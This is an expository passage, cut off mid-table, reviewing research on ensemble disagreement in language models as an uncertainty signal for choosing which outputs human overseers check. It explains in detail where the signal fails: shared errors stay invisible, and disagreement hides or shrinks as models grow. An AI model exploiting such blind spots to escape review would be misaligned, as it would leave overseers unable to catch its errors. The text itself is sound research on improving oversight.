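# Ensemble disagreement inside language models as an uncertainty signal for human oversight

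## What disagreement is supposed to tell an overseer

Ensemble disagreement is a way of estimating how far to trust a machine-learning model's output. The members of an ensemble each make a prediction for the same input, and the distance between their predictions serves as an uncertainty score. If the members agree, the answer is probably usable, but if their predictions differ widely, a person should check it. Researchers have long combined models to gain accuracy, but using disagreement to judge the uncertainty of deep neural networks dates mostly from the second half of the 2010s. Large language models give researchers new reason to study the method, because one such model can supply several predictions by itself and because people now receive far more model output than they can read.

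Suppose an insurer's language model has drafted 10,000 replies to customers asking what their policies cover, and 3,000 of them are wrong. Staff can check only 1,000 before the replies go out. If they pick at random, they will find about 300 errors. If they had a score that ranked every wrong reply above every right one, all 1,000 checks would find an error, and the error rate among the 9,000 unchecked replies would be 22% instead of 30%. An uncertainty score is useful to this overseer to the extent that it raises the number of errors found from 300 towards 1,000.

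An overseer can estimate a model's uncertainty in several ways. The model already assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and reading that probability takes almost no extra computation. The overseer can also ask the model for a verbalized confidence, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or ask it the same question ten times and count how often the replies match, which gives a sampling-based uncertainty.

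An independent ensemble consists of models pretrained separately from the start, which is expensive. Internal ensembles are cheaper substitutes whose members share most of one model's weights or training. Monte Carlo dropout runs one model several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. LoRA adapters are small trainable additions to a frozen model, so training five of them from different random starts produces five members. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, a few of which process each token, and one can compare the experts' outputs.

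A model that has learned a false rule about flood insurance may repeat it in ten samples out of ten and report high confidence. Ensembles are meant to expose such errors, because a second model trained separately may not have learned the same rule, and the two would then disagree. If both models have learned it, they will agree, and no measure of disagreement will detect the error.

### Calibration and error ranking

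Whether a score is calibrated has little to do with whether it separates correct replies from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p are correct. It adds that a model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time meets this definition perfectly. The insurer's staff couldn't use that score to choose which replies to check, because every reply would have the same number. They would be back to picking at random and finding 300 errors.

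Suppose every right reply scores 99.5% and every wrong one scores 99%. These scores are absurd as probabilities, since replies scored 99% are never right, but an overseer who checks the lowest scores first will find every wrong reply before reaching a right one. A score's ability to mark wrong answers as more suspect than right ones, whatever its numerical scale, is called error ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling the scores does not change the ranking if it preserves their order.

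Identical scores are a more serious fault than miscalibrated ones. With a few hundred checked replies, the insurer could learn that "99%" means the reply is wrong and relabel the scale, but no relabelling can separate 10,000 identical scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard ranking as the less useful property in deployment because a user cannot interpret it. That seems right for a customer deciding whether to act on a single reply, but wrong for an office that can check only a fixed number of replies. The office also needs calibration if it wants to estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked replies.

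### The usual measures, worked on five answers

Suppose the model gives five answers with these confidences:

| Answer | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right |
| B | 0.8 | right |
| C | 0.7 | wrong |
| D | 0.5 | right |
| E | 0.2 | wrong |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers: ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|. If A, B and C go in one bin and D and E in another, the upper bin has average confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.67, a gap of 0.13, and the lower has 0.35 and 0.50, a gap of 0.15. Weighting these gaps by three fifths and two fifths gives an ECE of 0.14. If all five answers go in a single bin, average confidence is 0.62 and accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE drops to 0.02 even though the model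 hasn't changed. Real evaluations use more answers and usually ten or more bins, but the result still depends on the binning, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, and guessing gives 0.5. The example has two wrong answers (C and E) and three right ones (A, B and D), which makes six pairs. E is less certain than all three right answers. C is less certain than A and B but more certain than D. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Measuring only ranking is practical for language models because it would be unfair to read either their stated confidence or the agreement among a few samples as a probability. As *How Uncertainty Estimation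 Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, models often state their confidence on a distorted scale, and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

The risk-coverage curve is closest to the overseer's problem. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself instead of abstaining or passing them on, and risk is the error rate within that share. If the system answers only A, coverage is 20% and risk is zero, and risk stays at zero when B is added. Adding C raises it to one third, adding D lowers it to one quarter, and at full coverage it is two fifths. The area under the curve is the average of those five risks, about 0.20. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.13, and random order would give 0.40 on average. The insurer operates at one point on such a curve, 90% coverage, and a score with a low average risk can still perform badly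 there.

The area under the risk-coverage curve has another advantage over AUROC, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated on image classifiers. Some uncertainty methods change the model's answers as well as its scores, so each method has a different set of errors to detect. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ConfidNet, an add-on network that estimates whether a classifier is right, beat Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it did better on the area under the risk-coverage curve, scoring 0.067 to ConfidNet's 0.073 (lower is better). Independent ensembles raise the same difficulty. Averaging corrects some errors, and those that remain may be harder to distinguish from correct answers, so AUROC can fall even when fewer errors get past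 the reviewer.

### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong answers and correct probabilities

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained or calibrated on. For example, after a flood, the insurer's customers start asking about business interruption, which they rarely asked about before. Much of the interest in ensembles comes from the hope that their disagreement will rise after such a shift when other scores do not change.

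The reasoning relies on distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome and remains even for a perfect model, as when a customer asks whether "the damage" is covered without saying what happened. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more data or a better model could reduce it. A vague question can be resolved by asking the customer to clarify, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for checking the policy. Since members of an ensemble have seen similar data and differ in what they learned from it, their disagreement should reflect the epistemic part. The usual formula for this part compares the entropy of the members' averaged prediction with the entropies of their individual predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split is a modelling convention,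 since the same variation may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs, identifying wrong answers and providing a sound probability are separate tasks for an uncertainty score, though papers often merge them. Suppose that 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 questions concern the unfamiliar subject and that the model gets 75% of them right. An overseer with a flawless detector of unfamiliar questions would spend the whole budget on those 1,000 and find 250 errors, fewer than random checking finds.

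*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that, on medical images, methods based on a network's internal features were better than confidence at spotting unfamiliar inputs but worse at spotting failures. Jaeger and colleagues tested how well scores from several research communities detect a classifier's own mistakes, using six image datasets and many kinds of shift. No method they took from the literature consistently beat the simplest score, the highest probability in the classifier's output. Specialised detectors of unfamiliar inputs did better only in a narrow range of cases, mainly on images from entirely foreign categories.

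Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also argue against treating uncertainty and unfamiliarity as the same thing. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. A familiar kind of photograph can produce high uncertainty if it has several objects in it. They also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which scored 96% on familiar pairs. They set the uncertainty threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs passed, and more than 95% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, passed too. This is a less serious problem for an overseer than for someone trying to detect unfamiliar inputs, because SNLI poses the same task with sentences from a different source. The model may have answered many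 of those pairs correctly, in which case low uncertainty was appropriate.

Their objection to ensembles is harder to dismiss. As familiar data accumulate, the members have less room to differ, and in the limit epistemic uncertainty goes to zero, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. A small test with three image classes used a Bayesian treatment of the classifier's last layer, which like an ensemble weighs many possible models. This method became worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs as the familiar data grew.

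### Why people expected ensembles to work

Around 2016, the standard way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty was to infer a probability distribution over its weights using Bayesian methods. Exact inference is intractable, and the approximations were slow and awkward to build. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed a much simpler method, which trains about five networks on the same data and averages their outputs. Each network has a different random start and sees the data in a different order. The loss must reward accurate probabilities, as the ordinary classification loss already does. An optional step also trains the networks on slightly perturbed inputs. Giving each network its own random resample of the data, a traditional way to make ensemble members differ, hurt performance because each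 network then saw only about 63% of the distinct examples.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. The predicted probabilities also improved. To test unfamiliar inputs, networks trained on handwritten digits were then tested on letters. Monte Carlo dropout confidently classified some letters as digits, while the ensemble's predictions were more spread out, increasingly so as members were added. The paper also proposed accepting confident predictions and sending the rest to a human or a simpler model. However, the ensemble members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. They were unanimous even though any digit would have been a wrong answer.

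Gillis and Trappenberg summarise later work that offers an explanation for why ensembles of separately trained networks differ from dropout. Networks with different random starts settle into distinct solutions separated by regions of high error, whereas dropout passes stay close to one solution. If that is right, internal ensembles should tend to underestimate the model's epistemic uncertainty.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) established the reputation of ensembles. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks, then degraded the test inputs step by step. For the two larger image datasets, they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, producing 80 shifted versions of each test set. For the click data, they replaced category values at random. They compared ten-member ensembles with other methods,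 including temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had found this simple method surprisingly effective on familiar inputs. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE of four methods across the shifted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (median / upper quartile) | ImageNet (median / upper quartile) | Ad clicks (median / upper quartile) |
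|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, the ensemble's advantage is largest under severe shift. Extra capacity does not explain this, because networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium and strong shift. Five members brought most of the gain. Temperature scaling also helped, but the calibration it achieved on familiar data did not hold under strong shift. It did harm on the click data, where dropout had the lowest ECE. The text experiment used a small recurrent network trained on ten newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others. Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently more uncertain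 on the new groups.

Calibration still worsened with shift for every method. Ensembles again did best on DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

These results do not establish that disagreement finds errors, because both studies mostly scored the confidence, entropy and calibration of the averaged prediction. Averaging helps by lowering confidence when confident members give different answers, but the average also reflects each member's own uncertainty. Measurements by Jaeger and colleagues allow disagreement and averaged confidence to be compared for dropout. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.070 for a single pass, 0.067 for the confidence of 50 averaged passes, and 0.077 for a measure of how far the passes differed. On corrupted images the figures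 were 0.289, 0.269 and 0.282. Disagreement alone ranked errors worse than averaged confidence in both cases, and worse than a single pass on ordinary images. These were internal ensembles of image classifiers, so the result may not transfer to language models, but a fair test of disagreement has to compare it with averaged confidence.

### What is different about language models

The most obvious difference between ensembles of image classifiers and ensembles of language models is cost. Researchers can afford to train ten image classifiers but not to pretrain a frontier language model ten times, which is why so much of the research concerns ensembles made from a single pretrained model using dropout, adapters or experts. The members of such an ensemble inherit the same false beliefs from pretraining. Even separately pretrained models learn from much of the same public text.

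Model size may itself affect disagreement. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found that simple networks disagreed less as they grew wider, while their accuracy stayed stable. He suggested that a wide network averages over many smaller networks it contains. For language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a "visible" part, which shows up as disagreement, and an "invisible" part, which does not.

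The insurer also can't look up how trustworthy its model's confidence is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also point out that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the later training that turns them into assistants makes their calibration worse.

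Disagreement is also harder to define when the output is free text. Image classifiers pick from a fixed set of labels, so two members of an ensemble either choose the same label or do not. Two language model replies can have the same meaning in different words, such as "Yes, up to the policy limit" and "You are covered, subject to a cap", and a measure that compares token probabilities will count this as disagreement. A long reply may also be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth. Before computing an AUROC for the insurer's replies, someone has to decide when two of them count as the same answer and when a reply counts as wrong.

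## What theory says disagreement can and cannot measure

It is easiest to see what a measure of disagreement responds to on yes/no questions, because there are no differently worded replies to compare. Suppose a customer asks an insurer whether a policy covers water damage in a cellar, and each member of an ensemble gives a probability that the answer is yes. The entropy of a prediction q measures how undecided it is: H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), summed over the possible answers y. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is 0 when the probability of yes is 0 or 1, and reaches 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers, when the probability is 0.5.

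### Splitting the entropy of the averaged prediction

Let q_1 to q_S be the predictions of S members and q̄ their average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(q_s ‖ q̄) = Σ q_s(y) log(q_s(y) / q̄(y)), measures how far member s lies from the average, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Its mean over the members is

(1/S) Σ_s KL(q_s ‖ q̄) = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_y q_s(y) log q_s(y) − Σ_y q̄(y) log q̄(y).

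The double sum is the members' average entropy with a minus sign, and the remaining term is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Rearranging gives the standard decomposition:

H(q̄) = average H(q_s) + average KL(q_s ‖ q̄).

The last term, the disagreement, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much knowing which member gave an answer would help in guessing that answer. Researchers usually read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They also call the disagreement the BALD score, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced this method, which uses the score to pick which examples a person should label next. In the paper's tests, BALD needed fewer labelled examples on average than the other selection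 methods to reach the same accuracy.

Here are three pairs of predictions for the cellar question, with all entropies in nats.

| Members' probability of "yes" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When one member assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, each is fairly confident, and disagreement makes up over half of the total entropy. When both assign 0.5, each is maximally uncertain, but their predictions match, so the disagreement score is zero. The score is also zero when both assign 99% to "no", even if the policy does cover the cellar and both are confidently wrong. An overseer who ranked questions by disagreement alone would put both zero-score cases last. Ranking by the entropy of the average prediction would move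 the uncertain pair to the top but leave the confidently wrong pair near the bottom.

### Visible and invisible loss

The entropies above depend only on the predictions, not on whether they are correct. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the loss instead. The loss on one question is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability a member gave to the right answer y, so a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.605. Averaged over many questions, any model's loss has two parts. The irreducible part, E, is the entropy of the outcome itself, which even a perfect model would incur. The reducible part is the average divergence of the model's predictions from the true probabilities.

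Now pool the members into one prediction. Adding and subtracting the pool's loss gives

average member loss − E = (average member loss − pool loss) + (pool loss − E).

The left side is the reducible loss of a typical member. The first bracket is the loss that pooling removes, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread. It is the visible part of the uncertainty, and the second bracket, the reducible loss that the pool still has, is the invisible part. Suppose the policy wording settles the cellar question, so that E is zero, and the right answer is yes:

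| Members' probability of "yes" | Average member loss | Removed by pooling (visible) | Left after pooling (invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 4.605 | 0 | 4.605 |

The largest loss in the table is entirely invisible.

The algebra works for any way of pooling, but geometric pooling makes the spread a proper measure of disagreement because the spread no longer depends on which answer is right. Geometric pooling averages the members' log probabilities and rescales: q^G(y) = exp((1/S) Σ_s log q_s(y)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The average member's loss then exceeds the pool's by exactly −log Z, which is the spread. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Z is 0.6 and the spread is 0.511. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, the spread is 0.112 whichever answer is right, whereas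 with ordinary averaging it is 0.043 if the answer is yes and 0.294 if the answer is no. When the members' predictions are close together, the spread nearly equals the BALD score.

The spread depends only on the members' predictions, so an overseer can compute it without knowing any right answers, which is its appeal. But this also means that a given set of predictions has the same spread whether those predictions are right or wrong. Whether high disagreement goes with error depends on how the members arrived at their predictions, and no formula applied to the outputs can guarantee that it does.

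Two cautions apply to the word "epistemic" here. Reducible loss measures what a model fails to extract from its input only if the model is calibrated. Otherwise, part of the loss is miscalibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public checkpoints and found that recalibrating them lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. But those were mostly base models, and the insurer's assistant has probably had the kind of later training that worsens calibration. The invisible part is also hard to measure because nobody knows E for natural text, so it has to be estimated.

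### Why a shared error leaves no trace

The same split exists for numerical predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 that the squared error of an averaged prediction equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, measured as their average squared distance from the mean. Suppose customers have 30 days to report a claim, and two members predict 58 and 62. Their average squared error is 904 and their disagreement is 4, so their mean, 60, has a squared error of 900. If they instead predict 28 and 32, their disagreement is still 4, but their mean is exactly right.

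Each member's prediction is the truth plus an error common to all members plus an error of its own. The common error cancels when one member's prediction is subtracted from another's, so it cannot affect any measure built from these differences. Adding members averages out their individual errors but leaves the common error in the pooled prediction.

In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extended this identity from squared error to a wide range of losses, including the log loss used for language models. They showed that an ensemble's expected loss is its members' average bias plus their average variance minus their diversity. They argue against maximising diversity for its own sake, because changing it usually changes the other two terms. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues observed this when they added a training penalty that pushed members apart.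 The spread grew at every model size, but the members became worse, which cancelled most of the gain. The visible uncertainty rose mainly because the total uncertainty had increased.

Ensemble members can share errors because they come from the same model family. If no model in the family can represent the truth, even the best one is wrong. More data pulls every trained member towards that best model, so disagreement shrinks while the error stays. An extreme case is a model that ignores the preceding text and always predicts each word at its overall frequency. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, and two of them trained on enough text would agree almost exactly.

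The standard entropy decomposition misclassifies this shared ignorance. Because it cannot appear as disagreement, it raises the members' average entropy, which researchers interpret as noise in the data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) give an example with a deep ensemble in *Position*, which argues that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. The networks had to fit a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. Regularisation, the pressure towards simple solutions during training, kept all the networks from following the oscillations. On the left, their predictions agreed and their noise estimates absorbed the errors. An overseer would have concluded that more data could not help on the left, where it would have helped most.

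*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, plays this problem down. It accepts that linear models fitted to a strongly curved relationship will count their own misfit as noise, but notes that this inconsistency vanishes once the models are expressive enough. That is true of error due to limited capacity, and Jiménez and colleagues grant that flexible networks can in principle represent almost any function. But the argument does not address bias caused by regularisation and finite data, as in the example above. Language models also still have capacity error, since their loss keeps falling as they grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the error disagreement misses falls faster with model size than the error it reveals, so disagreement would reveal a growing share of a shrinking total.

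Jiménez and colleagues also point out that differences among networks trained on one dataset from different random starts show how much the result depends on the start, but not how much it would have changed with a different sample of data. Even the part of the error that varies from model to model is therefore only partly visible in an ordinary deep ensemble.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

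Still, disagreement sometimes tracks error closely. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two chose different labels on new images. If each network has an error rate of ε, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. The measured rate was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different training data and different random starts had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the images. Networks that differed only in the random start had an error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7%. The insurer could use such a result to estimate its error rate without checking any replies.

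Jiang and colleagues attribute the match between disagreement and error to calibration. Suppose we train a great many copies of the model, and let q be the share that answer yes to a given question. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all questions with the same q, the right answer is yes for a fraction q of them. On questions where q is 0.8, two random copies disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. The right answer is yes for 80% of these questions, and a random copy gets those wrong 20% of the time. It gets the other 20% of questions wrong 80% of the time, so its error rate is also 32%. In general, both rates equal 2q(1 − q) for every q, so they also match overall. If calibration is imperfect, disagreement and error differ by at most a suitable measure of the calibration error.

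The match between disagreement and error holds for groups of questions but not for single ones. Earlier work had already shown that disagreement exceeds error on many inputs and falls below it on many others, and that these differences balance out. The calibration condition is also very demanding where q is 1, because it requires every unanimous answer to be right. It therefore assumes that the copies never all make the same error, which is exactly what the insurer is worried about.

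Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the condition is so strong that the conclusion follows almost immediately. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if the right answers followed its own predicted probabilities. The theorem then reduces to the claim that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct also predicts its error rate correctly. Checking the condition on new data requires the right answers for that data, which would be enough to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues concede this in their paper.

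The rewriting also removes any reference to an ensemble, so the same theorem covers two answers sampled from a single calibrated model and gives no reason to prefer separately trained copies to repeated sampling. It also shows that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty. Two members that both give each of two answers a probability of 0.5 have a BALD score of zero, but if each samples its answer from those probabilities, they will disagree half the time.

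Only experiments can show whether the condition holds under a distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on pictures in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for most combinations of training and test style. It did not match when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten classes from another source. Calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where an overseer would most want it. Yet in the same experiment the actual error rose almost in a straight line with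 the predicted error, so disagreement still ranked groups of images sensibly, even where the theory could not explain why.

### Disagreement that reflects training, not knowledge

A member's prediction depends on the training procedure as well as the data, and Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the procedure can completely determine the disagreement. In one construction, a hidden coin toss fixes whether the answer to a question is yes with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The training data concern a different question and carry no information about the coin. An ideal reasoner would keep both possibilities open, with an epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats, the same as for the members at 0.9 and 0.1 in the first table.

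Training does not produce such members. If a network learns to minimise its average loss over all the ways the coin might fall, its best prediction is 0.5, and every well-trained copy ends up there. In eight-member ensembles of small networks that Young trained, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368, so better training had removed the signal. The averaged prediction of 0.5 would still show an overseer that the model was undecided, but disagreement, the measure that is supposed to isolate the model's ignorance, would be almost zero.

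The opposite failure occurs when the data don't fully determine the model's weights. Young considers a linear model with 60 adjustable weights and 20 training examples. Training adjusts the weights only in the directions that the examples constrain, and in the other 40 directions each ensemble member keeps its random starting values. Disagreement on a new input is then proportional to the variance of those starting values, which the programmer chose. Doubling their typical size quadruples the disagreement, even though the examples constrain the model just as much as before. In ensembles of 256 models, the measured disagreement matched this formula with a median error of 1.9%. It equalled the correct uncertainty only where the starting scale happened to match the true spread of plausible weights.

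These are deliberately simple cases, and Young expects practical ensembles to fall somewhere between them. Young places networks trained to predict from examples in their prompt in the first group, so language models may belong there too. Disagreement may still rank errors well in a particular system, but the results imply that its size has no fixed meaning, so a threshold chosen for one training recipe may fail for another.

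### Whether larger models hide their disagreement

Kirsch derives vanishing disagreement in a different way, using ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all models trained on some data would answer 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The disagreement among single models is 0.368 nats. Now group the models at random into pairs and treat each pair's average as one member. Half of the pairs contain one model of each kind and average 0.5, so the disagreement between pairs falls to 0.184 nats. With groups of four, it is 0.087 nats. As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all possible models, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

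The total disagreement among the individual models is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them. Grouping only moves disagreement from the first term to the second, without anything being learned. For pairs, the other 0.184 nats is within the mixed pairs, so someone who sees only the averages cannot detect it.

Kirsch confirmed the effect with explicit groups of networks. In a toy problem, he fitted networks to four points on a noisy sine curve. As the groups grew from one network to 64, the disagreement between them faded, even far from the data. He then divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one to twelve and used the disagreement between groups to detect photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen. Detection gradually worsened as the groups grew. Random forests, which average many decision trees rather than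 neural networks, show the same effect.

On this basis, he suggests that a wide network, whose layers add up the contributions of many units, averages over smaller networks inside it. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with most of its disagreement hidden inside the members. He found that disagreement fell as networks widened in ten-member ensembles trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It fell on both the digits and unfamiliar pictures of clothing, but the AUROC for telling the two apart rose slightly with width, since all the scores can shrink while those for clothing stay higher. An overseer who always checks the 1,000 replies with the most disagreement would lose nothing, but one who checks every reply above a fixed level of disagreement would check fewer and fewer as the models grew.

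If a large network contains hidden disagreement, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch took one of the widest digit networks and trained ten masks, each keeping some weights and dropping the rest. The training rewarded differences between the masks as well as correct classification of the digits. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because rewarding differences may have created disagreement that played no part in the original network. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original network at detecting images of clothing when both used the entropy of their predictions.

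A second extraction needed no search. Many vision models average predictions made for each patch of an image, so Kirsch removed the averaging and treated the patches as ensemble members. On a difficult set of ImageNet photographs, disagreement among 49 patches in ResNet models separated easy images from hard ones better overall than the single model's entropy did. But calibration was worse throughout, and much of the advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. Patches also show different things, so their disagreement may partly reflect the content of the image rather than gaps in what the model has learned.

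All of this evidence comes from toy problems and vision models. Kirsch presents the internal averaging as a hypothesis and says that other explanations could account for the same results. One possibility comes from a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function regardless of their random initialization, though he considers any link between that result and his own speculative. A language model's disagreement might also legitimately shrink with size because a larger model has learned more. That is not an obvious explanation for the MNIST results, since accuracy hardly changed in those experiments.

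### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

So far, "epistemic uncertainty" has meant a mutual information, a reducible loss, and the uncertainty that more data would remove. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the field's discussion of these terms is incoherent because it uses two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric", for example, may refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, or the entropy that the model's predictions would still have after training on unlimited data. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

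Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the BALD score is only an estimate of how much a model's uncertainty would fall in the long run, and that it can be a poor one. They tested it on models that were simple enough for exact calculation and certain to converge on the truth eventually. With little data the score was often far off, because it relies on the model's own predictions of future data. Some earlier results suggest it would have been more accurate to assume that all the present uncertainty would vanish. The score still beats plain entropy at choosing which examples to label. They suggest this is because it tracks how much the next example would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more for that task than the long run. Its success at choosing examples is therefore poor evidence that it can find wrong answers.

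Young identifies a formal contradiction between the mutual-information measure and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. In a version of the coin example with no noise, the hidden coin completely determines the answer, so the measure counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic. But more data from the same source would not reduce that uncertainty, so by the usual definition none of it is epistemic, even though a single example of the right kind would remove it. Young proposes to distinguish uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from uncertainty that only a different source of data would reduce. This distinction matters in practice for the insurer, because the model may learn nothing about business interruption from thousands more routine questions about burst pipes, while one look at the relevant clause may settle the matter.

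Kirsch defends the mutual-information measure, arguing that it has strong theoretical and empirical support and requires only that training respond to new data in a roughly Bayesian way. The identities in the tables hold whatever their terms are called, so the two positions differ only on whether those terms measure a model's ignorance.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead define uncertainty as the loss one expects from the best available action. If the action is to state a number and the penalty is squared error, this expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state a probability and the penalty is the log loss, it is the entropy. Suppose a wrong reply costs the insurer £50 and a check costs £10. Sending a reply without checking it costs £50 × p on average, where p is the probability that it is wrong, so staff should check it whenever p is above 0.2. That choice is the same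 whether p is high because the customer's question was vague or because the model never learned the rule. Disagreement is useful here if it improves the estimate of p.

The model alone cannot provide that estimate, because every measure in this section starts from the members' own beliefs. The insurer would have to check a sample of replies at each level of disagreement, including those on which all members agreed.

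## How much separately trained language models disagree

Pretraining a language model several times is expensive, so most of what researchers know about disagreement between independent copies comes from small open models. One source is Pythia, a family of models built for research. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, which now has ten copies at each of five sizes. The copies differ in their random seeds, and with some exceptions their training went similarly.

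*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) reports 72 comparisons among these copies and many other public models. Of these, 28 use copies that differ only in their seed, and 27 use reruns or slightly changed training recipes. The other 17 pair models with larger differences, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of a Chinese model family. The researchers also trained their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. They scored the public models on 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on them.

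### Spread falls slowly as models grow

In every family, the spread (the loss that pooling removes) fell roughly as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in each member. The last column below gives the drop in spread for a tenfold increase in N, calculated from γ.

| Family | Members | Parameters per member | γ | Drop per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6 to 10 copies | 14 million to 405 million | 0.138 | 27% |
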